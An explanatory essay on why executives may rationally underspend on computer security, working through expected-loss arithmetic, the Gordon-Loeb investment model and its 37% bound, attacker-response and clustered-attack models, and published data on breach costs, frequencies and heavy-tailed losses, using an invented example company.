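# Why security spending looks irrational to executives with many projects

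## The decision and the figures it needs

Computer security is a yearly expense for nearly every company. The money pays for staff who watch the network, software that blocks or detects intruders, training, and the hours employees lose to passwords and checks. In return, the company gets a lower chance of a breach, in which an intruder gets into its systems and steals data, stops operations or takes money. The person who decides how much to spend on reducing that chance is usually an executive with many other projects to fund.

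Security is an odd purchase because its benefit is an event that does not happen. An executive can point to the revenue from a new product at the end of the year, but a year without a breach looks the same whether the security staff stopped three intruders or nobody tried to break in. Lawrence Gordon, a business-school professor, and Robert Richardson called this a paradox in the trade magazine Network Computing in April 2004, because the better the spending works, the less of its effect anyone can see or measure. TaoSecurity's *Calculating Security ROI Is a Waste of Time* (2004), a blog post from the same month, put the return on security at zero. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Security ROI* (2008), agreed that security earns nothing and exists to prevent losses. But a dollar of avoided loss raises profit as much as a dollar of revenue does, so he advised companies to weigh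 security like any other cost. An executive who takes that advice and has twenty projects competing for the same money may conclude that most security is not worth buying.

British figures give some idea of how concern about security can exceed commitment to it. In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the official survey by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), 72% of businesses called security a high priority for senior management, while only 31% had a board member responsible for it, partly because some have no formal board. One small health and social care business told interviewers that it could not simply spend £18,000 on new computers, given the state of the economy at the time. Among businesses that had noticed a breach or an attack, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0. That is partly because DSIT counts failed attempts,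 such as a fraudulent email that nobody answered, but this is still the experience most managers have to go on. Very costly incidents are rare, and DSIT warns that a survey of this size has trouble capturing them.

### Terms and an example company

The expected loss, which practitioners call the annualised loss expectancy, is the chance of a breach in a year multiplied by its average cost. A 1% yearly chance of losing $50 million gives an expected loss of $0.5 million a year, but on average the company loses nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $50 million in the other. An expected loss can therefore hide tail risk, the risk of rare, very large losses, because a small frequent loss and a huge rare one can give the same figure.

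An executive's portfolio is all the projects or businesses whose combined results the executive answers for. A loss that would ruin a single project may look bearable next to the profits of nineteen others.

The cost of a breach also has to be split according to who pays. The private loss is the part that the company bears, such as the investigation, the repairs and the customers who leave. The external harm is the part that falls on customers, suppliers and the public, such as a person whose stolen identity a thief uses to borrow money. The computer scientist Robert Sloan and the law professor Richard Warner make the same split in *How Much Should We Spend to Protect Privacy?* (2019). They write that a business that wants to maximise profit should choose the most effective defence that costs no more than the expected business losses it prevents. Their separate rule for protecting consumers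 counts the consumers' losses instead of the company's, and they expect profit-driven businesses to fall short of it.

A single fictional company makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Its figures are round numbers invented so that readers can check each step by hand, and they are not estimates for any industry.

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| The example company | 20 projects; $2 billion turnover; $100 million yearly profit before security costs and breaches |
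| Chance of a breach without a security programme | 1% a year for each project |
| Private loss from a breach | $50 million on average (nine in ten cost $10 million, one in ten costs $410 million) |
| External harm from a breach | $100 million |
| Basic programme | $0.125 million per project a year; cuts the chance from 1% to 0.5% |
| Strong programme | $0.375 million per project a year, $0.25 million more than the basic one; cuts the chance to 0.25% |

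The $50 million average comes from nine breaches at $10 million and one at $410 million, which add up to $500 million. No breach at this company costs close to the average. The usual one costs a fifth of it, and the large one wipes out more than four years of profit. For the whole company, the basic programme costs $2.5 million a year and the strong programme costs $7.5 million.

### The argument in one line

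Sloan gave the simplest version of the case against spending at a George Mason University panel in June 2017. He said medium and large companies treat their security staff as an extra cost that brings in no revenue, and he put the chance of a breach at around a tenth of 1%. At those odds, he called it "a very rational decision" to leave $10 million unspent and risk a $250 million breach, according to *More Data is Necessary to Make Defending Against Security Breaches a Rational…* (Ryan, 2017). The $250 million figure is realistic, since Target, the American retailer whose 2013 breach came up in the same discussion, reported gross expenses of $252 million, according to AIwire's *Researcher* (2015).

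The sum takes one step:

$$0.001 \times \$250 \text{ million} = \$0.25 \text{ million}$$

The company would pay $10 million to avoid an average loss of $250,000, or forty times what the protection is worth to it. Even this assumes that the spending removes the risk entirely. If it only halved the chance of a loss, the benefit would be $125,000.

Ryan's account gives no period for the cost or the chance, so $10 million might be a yearly bill or a single outlay that protects the company for some time. This makes little difference, because even if the chance is yearly and the protection lasts ten years, the expected saving is $2.5 million, and the outlay would take about forty years to pay for itself. The conclusion also holds for a wide range of estimates of the storm's cost, which would have to reach $10 billion before $10 million became a fair price. It is more promising to dispute the chance,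 since at 4% a year the expected yearly saving would equal the $10 million spent.

In this argument, a "rational" executive chooses the option that, given the figures, leaves the company with the most money on average. A rival explanation is that the executive makes a mistake. Financial Cryptography's *Selling Security using Prospect Theory. Or not* (2008) quotes an essay by Schneier on how people choose between losses. Buying security means accepting a small, certain loss to avoid a large, uncertain one, and people tend to gamble instead. Someone who gambles might decide differently after seeing the calculation, but Sloan's executive has already done it and will decide differently only if one of the figures changes.

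Sloan still wanted companies to answer for their own security and their customers', and he complained at the same panel that they escape liability for many breaches. His remedy was better data. He and Warner argue that businesses don't know the probability or cost of a breach accurately enough, and therefore spend too much or too little. That argument is hard to reconcile with the panel remark, because if nobody has good figures for the chance of a breach, the tenth of 1% is itself a guess, and the decision is only as rational as the guess is good. Sloan and Warner also think that many businesses fail to protect even their own profits, partly because they lack people who understand risk management, so some low spending is probably just a mistake.

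### Where the argument came from

The idea that insecurity might follow from sensible choices was about sixteen years old by then. Its best-known source is *Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper by Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge. Anderson argued that perverse incentives caused at least as much insecurity as technical shortcomings did, whereas many of his colleagues thought better cryptography, firewalls and software tools would solve the problem.

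Anderson's opening example is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security, because bearing the losses led them to spend the money better. The example is a reason not to judge a company by the size of its security budget. Anderson derives a general rule from it, that trouble can be expected wherever the party able to protect a system is not the party that suffers when protection fails.

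Anderson took a second case from the economist Hal Varian. A computer user might happily spend $100 on software that protects their own machine, but would hardly spend $1 to stop that machine from attacking Amazon, because the user gets nothing for preventing harm to others. Anderson concluded that the builders of security systems often want to dump risk on other people, and that this is often "perfectly rational".

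Anderson (2012), in *Security Economics*, recalled that about 17 people heard him present the paper at a conference in December 2001. He credited Varian with solving the puzzle of the thrifty American banks by identifying it as moral hazard, which means taking less care when someone else bears the cost. The two men organised the first Workshop on the Economics of Information Security (WEIS) in June 2002, and a field grew around it. Gordon and his colleague Martin Loeb contributed a model of how much a company should invest in security. In 2006, *The Economics of Information Security*, a survey in *Science* (Anderson and Moore, 2006), described incentives as becoming as important as technical design. WEIS's *Call for Papers* announced the 25th workshop for June 2026 in Berkeley. According to WEIS's *Program* (2026), the keynote by Susan Athey of Stanford concerned firms and policymakers who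 acknowledge catastrophic cyber risk but do little about it, while advances in AI make attackers more capable.

Schneier (2004), in *Hacking the Business Climate for Network Security*, described security from an executive's point of view. A company treats security like any other business risk and looks for adequate protection at a reasonable price. Protection takes time and money, removes useful functions and annoys the people who have to work with it. A successful attack brings bad press, angry customers and some downtime, all of which pass. So a smart company does what everyone else does and no more. Schneier applied the same reasoning to software companies. If the head of one told the board that earnings per share would fall by a third because the company was finally going to take security seriously, the board would fire that person, and Schneier wrote that he would do the same.

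Schneier's example of security spending that executives did approve is the firewall, a filter between a company's network and the outside. Companies installed firewalls everywhere because auditors had started to demand them, although most were set up so badly that they hardly worked. Executives reasoned as they had before, but failing an audit now cost more than buying a firewall. This part of Schneier's account has held up better than his premise that intrusions had not really affected any company's bottom line. He wrote that in 2004, nine years before Target's breach, though he already thought the risks were rising.

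None of this proves that companies spend too little. In *Economics of Information Security*, course slides based on a 2007 keynote by Anderson, Sloan notes that governments and security vendors have called for much higher spending for decades. He cites a measured return on security of about 20% a year and infers that total spending "may be about right". The inference has some merit, because if companies had badly neglected security, cheap and obvious measures would still be available and the return should be far higher. But a company's return counts only what the company saves, so spending could be about right for shareholders and too low for everyone else.

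### What a checker has to ask

A director, finance chief or regulator who receives a sum like Sloan's can take it apart with five questions, in this order.

1. Is the average right? Schneier's *Security ROI* has a small demonstration of how much hangs on this. An embarrassing incident that would cost $20 million, with odds of 1 in 10,000 a year, justifies $2,000 of spending. If the finance chief thinks the cost is $10 million, the budget halves. If a vendor turns up odds of 1 in 1,000, it grows tenfold. At the example company, an executive who had seen only ordinary breaches would put the average at $10 million and be wrong by a factor of five.

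2. Is the portfolio as safe as it looks? Twenty projects seem to spread the risk, and they do if breaches strike them separately. Projects that share a login system or a supplier can fall together.

3. Whose payoff does the decision maximise? The $50 million average loss belongs to the company and, through it, to the shareholders. The executive who signs the budget has a salary, a bonus and a job to lose, and these need not rise and fall with the company's losses.

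4. Who else does a breach hurt? The example breach does $100 million of external harm, twice the private loss, and not a dollar of it appears in a sum that counts only what the company pays.

5. What does the fine add? The relevant figure is the expected fine, the size of the fine multiplied by the chance that a breach leads to one. A fine that looks enormous in the newspaper adds little to the executive's sum if regulators seldom impose it.

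## Comparing the cost of security with the loss it prevents

Sloan's executive had to accept or refuse a single $10 million purchase. A company can add most security in smaller steps, such as hiring one more analyst or checking its logs daily instead of weekly, so someone has to decide where to stop. For now, suppose the example company's executive knows the chance of a breach and its average cost exactly.

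### Annualised loss expectancy

Analysts usually split the expected loss, or annualised loss expectancy (ALE), into the cost of one occurrence (the single loss expectancy, SLE) and the number of occurrences to expect in a year (the annual rate of occurrence, ARO):

$$\text{ALE} = \text{SLE} \times \text{ARO}$$

A safeguard is worth buying if it lowers the annualised loss expectancy (ALE) by more than it costs per year. At the example company, the ALE is $0.5 million per project, or $10 million for all 20, which is a tenth of yearly profit. The basic programme costs $2.5 million and halves the total ALE to $5 million, for a net saving of $2.5 million.

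The strong programme lowers the ALE to $2.5 million. It saves $7.5 million and costs $7.5 million, so a vendor could truthfully tell the board that it pays for itself. But the company would be $2.5 million a year worse off than with the basic programme, because the extra $5 million of spending saves only another $2.5 million. A board can easily miss this if it compares each programme with doing nothing rather than with the next cheaper option.

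### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002) made that comparison dollar by dollar in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They considered a company deciding how much more to spend protecting one "information set", such as a customer list or a website. The vulnerability, *v*, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more. *L* is the cost of a successful attack multiplied by the probability that an attack occurs. For the example company, it is simplest to assume that an attack is certain every year, so *v* is the 1% yearly chance of a breach and *L* is the $50 million average cost. The expected loss is *vL*, or $0.5 million a year.

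The company then spends *z* on security, and the probability of a breach falls from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*). Gordon and Loeb assumed that every extra dollar lowers this probability, but by less than the dollar before it, and that enough money can bring it as close to zero as the company likes without ever reaching zero. The net benefit is the reduction in expected loss minus the spending:

$$\left(v - S(z,v)\right)L - z$$

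The first dollars spent on security each prevent more than a dollar of loss, and later ones prevent less. The net benefit is greatest when the last dollar spent prevents exactly one dollar of loss.

The example company's programmes follow one of the two formulas that Gordon and Loeb worked through, with *z* in millions of dollars:

$$S = \frac{v}{1 + 8z}$$

The 8 stands for how productive the spending is. With *vL* at 0.5, the next dollar saves 4/(1 + 8*z*)² dollars. Setting that equal to 1 gives 1 + 8*z* = 2, so *z* is 0.125.

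| Spending per project ($ million) | Chance of a breach | Expected loss ($ million) | Spending plus expected loss ($ million) | Saved by the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.500 | 0.500 | $4.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.71% | 0.357 | 0.407 | $2.04 |
| 0.125 (basic programme) | 0.5% | 0.250 | 0.375 | $1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.33% | 0.167 | 0.417 | $0.44 |
| 0.375 (strong programme) | 0.25% | 0.125 | 0.500 | $0.25 |

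The best choice is the basic programme, which costs a quarter of the expected loss. The strong programme costs $0.25 million more per project and saves the company only another $0.125 million. The company's owners are right to refuse it if they count only their own losses and care only about the average loss.

The optimal amount to spend is very sensitive to the estimated loss from a breach. If the executive considers only ordinary breaches and so underestimates the average loss at $10 million, the expected loss comes to $0.1 million. The first dollar of security then appears to save 80 cents, so spending nothing seems best. Doubling the chance of a breach from 1% to 2% would raise the optimum by only about 83%, to $0.229 million.

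Gordon and Loeb also found that the most vulnerable information is not always the best place to spend. Under their second formula, in which *S* is *v* raised to the power α*z* + 1 (α is again productivity), very exposed information is extremely expensive to protect. In one example with *L* at $400,000, spending is worthwhile only if the vulnerability is between roughly 10% and 70%. They had in mind cases such as a company trying to sell a division, where the news can leak through so many employees and business contacts that watching them all costs a great deal and helps little. The University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where both men worked, reported that tests in several settings had at least partly confirmed the model.

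### The 37% rule

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both formulas, the best amount to spend is never more than about 37% (1/e) of the expected loss. Sloan's executive faced an expected loss of $250,000, so the rule would cap spending at about $92,000, less than 1% of the $10 million price.

Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, extended the proof to every breach function that is "log-convex", which means that each extra dollar removes no larger a fraction of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. (Yuliy Baryshnikov proved the same thing independently that year.) The reasoning is short. Write *R* for the expected loss that remains at the optimum *z\**. The last dollar saves one dollar, which is a fraction 1/*R* of what remains. Every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction, so the expected loss must have started at *R* e^(*z\**/*R*) or higher. Therefore

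$$\frac{z^*}{vL} \le \frac{z^*}{R}\,e^{-z^*/R} \le \frac{1}{e}$$

The last step holds because *x* e^(−*x*) is never larger than 1/e, or about 37%, which it reaches at *x* = 1. A company reaches this ceiling only if every dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk and the spending equals the loss that remains. It then spends 37% of the original expected loss, still loses another 37% to breaches on average, and is better off by the other 26%. A company that treats 37% as a target will therefore usually overspend.

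Lelarge justifies log-convexity by arguing that the effects of independent protections multiply. If one filter stops half of all attacks and a second stops half of the rest, a quarter get through, and a company that buys the best value first gets a smaller proportional gain from each later purchase. But this argument assumes that the company can buy a fraction of a protection, and many protections are sold only as a whole. Suppose the only product on the market costs $0.4 million per project and cuts the chance of a breach from 1% to 0.1%. It reduces the expected loss by $0.45 million, so the company should buy it, even though it costs 80% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb knew that their rule could fail when there were fixed costs, and they left open whether it held for all smooth functions that met their assumptions. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that it does not, with functions that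 justify spending half of the expected loss and, under looser assumptions, close to all of it.

The other important assumption is that the company is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about averages. Gordon and Loeb thought this reasonable for most security decisions but excluded catastrophic losses, for which they expected companies to be more cautious and spend more. A board that fears the example company's $410 million breach could reasonably go beyond the basic programme, but it can't use the model or the 37% rule to work out how far to go.

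### Attackers who respond

Gordon and Loeb treated the probability of an attack as fixed. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, added an attacker who responds to the defender's security. The defender moves first, and its spending determines the probability *s* that a single attempt succeeds. The attacker then chooses how many attempts to make. Each attempt costs *c*, and the attacker gains *G* if at least one succeeds, which has probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*y* for *y* attempts. The attacker makes no attempts if *s* is at most 1 − e^(−*c*/*G*), roughly the point at which an attempt costs more than it brings in on average. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to reach this threshold the "price of deterrence".

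Attackers in this model try hardest against moderately vulnerable targets, because very weak ones fall after a few attempts and strong ones are not worth the effort. A very vulnerable company that spends a little on security may therefore just attract more attempts. As a result, the best level of spending tends to change abruptly. Depending on the figures, the defender should pay the full cost of deterrence, spend nothing, or spend an amount in between.

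In one example, a breach costs the defender $100,000 and gains the attacker the same amount, and each attempt costs the attacker $10,000. To deter attacks, the defender must reduce the success rate of an attempt to about 9.5%. If the rate starts just below 80%, the defender should spend about $94,000 to do this, whereas Gordon and Loeb's formula gives about $26,000 for the same figures. If the rate starts slightly above 80%, the defender should spend nothing.

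Ebel and Mitra conclude that a rational defender may spend up to the whole potential loss *L*, but in their example the attacker gets into the undefended system about 94% of the time, so the expected loss is already close to *L*. A risk-neutral company never gains by spending more than its expected loss, whether attackers respond or not. The attacker's response affects how close to that limit the company may have to go.

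The example company's refusal still makes sense. After the basic programme, its remaining expected loss is $0.25 million per project, the same as the extra cost of the strong programme. Even if the extra spending deterred every attacker, the company would only break even. Ebel and Mitra also assume that the defender knows the attacker's costs and gains, which a real company can only guess at.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models a defender who runs an AI system and can pay to find weaknesses before the attacker does, or to end a break-in sooner. In a Stackelberg model, one side commits first and the other responds, as in Ebel and Mitra's model. If the attacker finds a weakness first, the loss grows for as long as the break-in lasts. The attacker gives up once the defender's discovery rate multiplied by its repair rate reaches a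 threshold, which is higher when a break-in is worth more to the attacker and lower when searching is expensive.

Fully deterring an attacker can cost less than the loss it prevents and still not be the best choice. Majumdar and Chavan illustrate this with a model whose numbers are not fitted to data on real attacks. At one set of prices, a defender who spends nothing extra has an expected loss of 4 units, and the attacker succeeds half the time. Full deterrence would cost about 3.4. The best plan spends about 1.4 on a little more discovery and a lot more repair, and accepts a one-in-three chance of a break-in. Break-ins are then short enough to reduce the expected loss to about 1.6, for a total of 3.0.

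Their split reveals a gap in the older model, which assumes that spending can only make a breach less likely. Companies also spend on backups and on practising their response, which reduce the cost of a breach. If the example company already has the basic programme, cutting the average cost of a breach from $50 million to $40 million would be worth $50,000 per project a year. An executive who has turned down the strong programme might still pay for that reduction.

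### Attacks that come in clusters

Attacks often arrive in bursts, for instance after someone publishes a flaw in widely used software. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) represents this by having each attack temporarily raise the chance of another. The company in the model faces about 60 attacks a year, loses $10,000 on average to each one that succeeds, and can adjust its spending over time. Its best policy is to spend more during a burst and less afterward. This raises the net benefit by 15% over the best constant budget if the company starts with almost no protection, and by 2.6% if it starts with a lot.

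Callegaro and colleagues also report that more clustering justifies substantially more investment. But in the comparison behind that finding, they change how quickly the danger fades after an attack, which also changes the number of attacks. By their formula, the more clustered case has about 61 attacks in the year and the less clustered one about 33. Nearly twice as many attacks would be expected to justify more spending even without more clustering.

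In a second comparison, a company that ignores clustering but has the right average number of attacks loses less than 1% of the net benefit. One that also underestimates the average, at 27 attacks instead of 61, loses about 8 to 11%. So for a risk-neutral company, counting attacks correctly matters much more than modelling their timing. The size of the largest losses has no separate effect in this model, because Callegaro and colleagues also have the company maximise an average. They note that it would affect the best policy under a different objective.

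### The case that companies already spend enough

In all of these models, a company that spends the right amount still has breaches. Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, calls this "optimally imperfect security" in *Are Firms and Consumers Investing Enough in Data Security?*. Romanosky objects to people who treat each breach as proof that the victim spent too little. Perfect security would cost far more than it saved, so a world without breaches would be a sign that companies were overspending. The example company spends exactly the optimum when it has the basic programme in all 20 projects, and it should still expect a breach about once every ten years.

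Romanosky adds that breaches may not hurt much. Losses come to less than 1% of a company's revenue, according to Romanosky's 2016 cost data, and people who had received letters about a breach seemed fairly comfortable with how the company had responded. Executives also have legal, tax, supply and staffing risks to manage, and security should get less money if a careful assessment ranks it below those. Romanosky concludes only that researchers have made "little effort to test the null hypothesis" that companies already take enough care, and so have little reason to reject it.

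This is a good argument against inferring underspending from headlines. But it doesn't show that companies spend the right amount, because that hypothesis is untested and may well be false. Romanosky partly concedes this and suggests that the real problem may be that nobody can measure security well enough to tell. Researchers have not established which protections work best, and the insurers in Romanosky's research set their premiums largely by a customer's size and industry. In the Gordon-Loeb model, this means that nobody knows *S*. The example company can calculate its optimum because its formula includes the number 8, but real companies don't know the corresponding number for themselves.

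The comparison also depends on whose losses are counted. Romanosky expects companies to keep minimising their own costs until someone can identify and quantify the harm to others, and doubts that most victims suffer any concrete harm. In Lelarge's model, companies underspend even if each one calculates its own costs and benefits correctly. Computers on a network can infect each other, so a company that protects itself also protects its neighbours, who pay nothing for it. Each company stops spending when another dollar would save it less than a dollar, even if that dollar would also save others money, so total spending is always too low for the network as a whole. Sometimes protection is worth buying only if most other companies have it, so most companies wait for the others to buy it first.

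In "Cybersecurity is not very important", an essay revised in March 2019, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko argued more broadly that the world was doing remarkably well, even though breaches were increasing and hysteria about them was increasing faster (Improbable Research, *How much cybersecurity is enough to save the world?*, 2019). He wrote that none of the predicted giant digital catastrophes had happened, and that methods borrowed from the physical world had limited the damage, an approach he called "chewing gum and baling wire". In *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, Schneier called the essay worth reading.

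Odlyzko's best evidence is that companies often didn't adopt basic security measures they knew about. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he pointed out that experts had recommended the same measures for decades, including backups, two-factor authentication and staff training, and that these would have prevented most of the damaging attacks. He inferred that security had not been very important to companies, since they mostly faced ordinary crime and mistakes.

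The inference works only if the companies judged the risk well and bore the losses themselves. A company that had misjudged the risk, or whose customers bore the losses, would have behaved in the same way. In the same interview, Odlyzko said that the companies that lost huge databases of personal information had not thought the risk worth strong protection, and "now see that they were wrong". He regarded these cases as a small share of all attacks, which is true, but one breach in ten at the example company accounts for 82% of the losses.

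In his post *Why Internet Security Is So Bad*, Schneier (2019) accepted that bad security had not affected people enough to become an issue. He worried that this would change once computers could act in the physical world, where a failure could kill someone.

The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance of getting through twenty years without one is about two in three, and people who have just done so will find the 2% hard to believe. Odlyzko himself told Communications of the ACM that there would "surely" be a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" one day, and that governments should prepare for it as they do for earthquakes and solar storms, by making sure the country can recover. He thought businesses should concentrate on protecting themselves.

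## Estimating how often breaches happen and how large they get

The calculations so far used known values for the chance of a breach and its average cost. In practice, executives have to estimate both from their company's own history or somebody else's data. The easiest mistake is to use the cost of a typical breach instead of the average, which can be dozens of times higher.

### What breaches have cost companies

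Romanosky's 2016 study is the best-known evidence that breaches are cheap. Its abstract, quoted in Schneier's *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think* (2016), describes a sample of more than 12,000 events, including data breaches, privacy violations and phishing. A typical event cost the company about $200,000, or 0.4% of its yearly revenue. Romanosky told eWEEK that this was far less than retailers lose to theft and stock errors (1.3% of revenue) or companies lose to online fraud (0.9%), and that higher losses would have given companies a strong incentive to improve security. According to RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016), breaches also cost companies less than corruption or bad debt.

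These comparisons set yearly losses, such as shoplifting, against the cost of a single breach. Many companies go years without a breach, so the yearly cost of a typical breach is even lower than 0.4% of revenue. But the expected loss depends on the average, and $200,000 is the cost of a typical event. In the 719 malicious data breaches covered by *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021), the median loss was $0.53 million and the average was $24.9 million, 47 times as much. The paper used records from Advisen, which also supplied Romanosky's data.

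Benjamin Dean, a researcher at Columbia University, argued in 2015 that even the famous breaches had cost companies little in the end. Insurers reimbursed Target for $90 million of its $252 million in breach expenses, and tax deductions saved it another $57 million. That left $105 million, roughly 0.1% of Target's 2014 sales.

Dean's subtraction shows what the breach cost Target's shareholders, but an executive should be careful about using the lower figure to set a security budget. Security spending is also tax-deductible, so tax reduces the cost of security and the cost of a breach in about the same proportion. Insurance premiums have to cover the insurer's payouts over the years. But insurance does weaken the case for security if premiums depend mainly on a customer's size and industry, as Romanosky found, because a company that spends more on security then saves its insurer money and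 gets little of it back.

### Current figures

More recent estimates of the cost of a breach range from $83,000 to $14 million, depending on which breaches the source counts and whether it gives a median or an average. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses a commercial database of over 150,000 publicly known incidents. IBM (2026) reports an average for 602 breached organisations (sample size from Infosecurity Magazine's *The Average Cost of a Data Breach Rises to $5 Million*, 2026). Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) and NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) use insurance claims. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) covers losses from 2008 to 2020.

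| Source and sample | Median | Average | Largest losses | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyentia Institute, all companies, 2015–2024 | $603,000 | $14 million | 5% above $32 million | Most incidents have no recorded loss |
| Cyentia Institute, turnover of $1–10 billion | $1.8 million | Not given | 5% above $61.8 million | Same |
| IBM, 2025–2026 | Not given | $4.99 million | Not given | Small sample for such uneven losses |
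| Verizon, 38,181 US claims, 2019–2025 | $83,000 | Withheld | 2.5% above $5 million | Insured losses only |
| Verizon, turnover above $250 million | $283,000 | Withheld | 2.5% above $22 million | Same |
| NetDiligence, turnover of $2 billion or more, 2020–2024 | Not given | Not given | 24% at $5 million or more | Only 235 claims |
| *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events*, 2008–2020 | Under $2 million | Not given | 1.4% above $100 million; 0.17% above $1 billion | Older data |

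The choice of source can matter more than any trend. For 2024, the Cyentia Institute's usual database gives a median loss of $950,000. The report that gives this median also has a headline figure of almost $3 million for a typical incident that year, which is a trend estimate. Losses that the news-tracking service Feedly picked up in 2024 had a median of $28.5 million, because journalists mostly cover big breaches. An executive who learns about breaches from the news will therefore think they are much more expensive than an executive who reads insurers' files does.

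Insurance claims can overstate or understate typical losses. Verizon started with 69,683 claims but left out those on which the insurer neither paid nor set aside any money, often because the loss was below the deductible, and this raises the median. But claims also omit uninsured costs and stop at the policy limit. For attacks and failures that spread through widely used software, the top 2.5% of claims exceeded $100 million, and the real losses were higher because those amounts were limits on coverage. Lawsuits can also take years, and 60% of the claims from 2025 were still open.

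Verizon's researchers withheld the average so that it wouldn't spread on social media, saying only that it had seven figures, which makes it at least 12 times the median. They preferred the median because a few extreme cases distort the average. That is sensible for describing a typical breach, but an expected loss has to include the extreme cases because the company has to pay for them too.

IBM publishes the average loss from a breach, but its sample of 602 breaches is too small to estimate it reliably. If 0.17% of losses exceed $1 billion, as in the 2008–2020 data, a random sample of that size has a little over a one-in-three chance of containing none of them. A single $1 billion loss would add about $1.7 million to the average, a third of IBM's figure.

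Company size also makes a large difference. About 98% of NetDiligence's claims came from companies with less than $2 billion in turnover. Only 0.7% of these claims reached $5 million, compared with 24% of claims from larger companies. The example company, with exactly $2 billion in turnover, would be among the smallest in the larger group. Its invented losses are larger than the Cyentia Institute's figures for companies of its size, which put half of losses below $1.8 million and only 5% above $61.8 million.

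Share prices could in principle capture costs that these records miss, such as customers who leave years later. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) cites several studies in which breached companies' shares fell immediately. An immediate fall is weak evidence of a lasting loss, since investors may overreact at first. Even if the fall lasts, adding it to the direct costs would count some costs twice, because the lower share price already reflects the bills investors expect the company to pay.

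### How often breaches happen

To estimate how often breaches happen, an analyst has to know how many companies didn't have one as well as how many did. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* is useful for learning how intruders get in, but it describes its data as "a sample of convenience", so an analyst can't use it to estimate a company's yearly chance of a breach.

The Cyentia Institute estimates that in 2024 a typical organisation had a 9.3% chance of at least one significant incident in the next year, up from 2.5% in 2008. This is an upper bound because the calculation leaves out organisations that have never had a known incident. Companies with $1–10 billion in turnover have a chance about 20% above the median, and those with $10–100 billion have about two and a half times the median chance. The chance has risen for small companies and fallen for the very largest.

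Multiplying 9.3% by the $14 million average gives an expected loss of about $1.3 million a year. Halving the risk would then be worth roughly $650,000, so a typical company would be right to refuse a programme like the example company's, which costs $2.5 million in total. This supports the view that many companies already spend enough. The estimate could be wrong in either direction, because the 9.3% is probably too high and the $14 million leaves out most indirect costs.

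These data also let us check Sloan's tenth of 1%. If 1.4% of incidents cost more than $100 million, a typical company has about a 0.13% yearly chance of such a loss, close to what Sloan assumed. The risk is higher for a company as large as Target. Among companies with more than $10 billion in turnover, 5% of recorded losses exceed $266 million. Combined with the higher frequency of incidents at companies with $10–100 billion in turnover, that gives about a 1.2% yearly chance of a loss that large, twelve times Sloan's figure. A $250 million loss at those odds costs $3 million a year on average. Spending $10 million every year to prevent it would still be a bad deal, but a single $10 million payment that removed the risk for ten years would be worthwhile.

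An executive also has to check whether a published rate is for a whole organisation or a single project. The Cyentia Institute's 9.3% is for a whole organisation, whereas the example company's 1% is for one project. If the company runs the basic programme in all 20 projects and breaches strike them independently, its yearly chance of at least one breach is 9.5%. Someone who applied the 9.3% to each project would expect almost two breaches a year.

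The company's own history can't show precisely how likely a breach is. Suppose its 20 projects go five years without one. If each project has a 1% chance of a breach per year, this happens 37% of the time. At 0.5% it happens 61% of the time, and at 2% it happens 13% of the time. It doesn't become as rare as 5% until the yearly chance reaches about 3%. Five years without a breach are therefore consistent with probabilities that would justify very different security budgets.

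### Heavy-tailed losses

Losses are heavy-tailed when the few largest cases make up much or most of the total. Researchers often describe the largest ones with a power law, in which the chance that a loss is bigger than *x* is

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{u}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

for any *x* above a threshold *u*. The exponent α is the tail index. If it is 2, a loss ten times as large is a hundred times as rare. If it is 0.7, a loss ten times as large is only five times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size adds twice as much to the average as the step before. The sum never stops growing, and the average is infinite. This happens whenever the index is 1 or lower. Above 1 the average is finite, but it can still be far above the threshold. Losses larger than *u* average α/(α − 1) times *u*, which is twice *u* for an index of 2 and eleven times *u* for an index of 1.1.

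Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, analysed 956 losses of personal data between 2000 and 2008. They found that the sizes of losses above about 70,000 records followed a power law with an estimated index of 0.7 ± 0.1. The index hardly changed while the number of events rose steeply, and it was similar for businesses, schools, governments and medical institutions. Maillart and Sornette inferred that once intruders are inside an organisation, taking a huge number of records is not much harder than taking a few.

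Other researchers found a less extreme pattern. Schneier (2015), in *Are Data Breaches Getting Larger?*, cited a study by Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest, who concluded that breaches had become neither larger nor more frequent. A lognormal distribution fitted the sizes well, meaning that the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. Such a distribution can have a very long tail, but its average is always finite.

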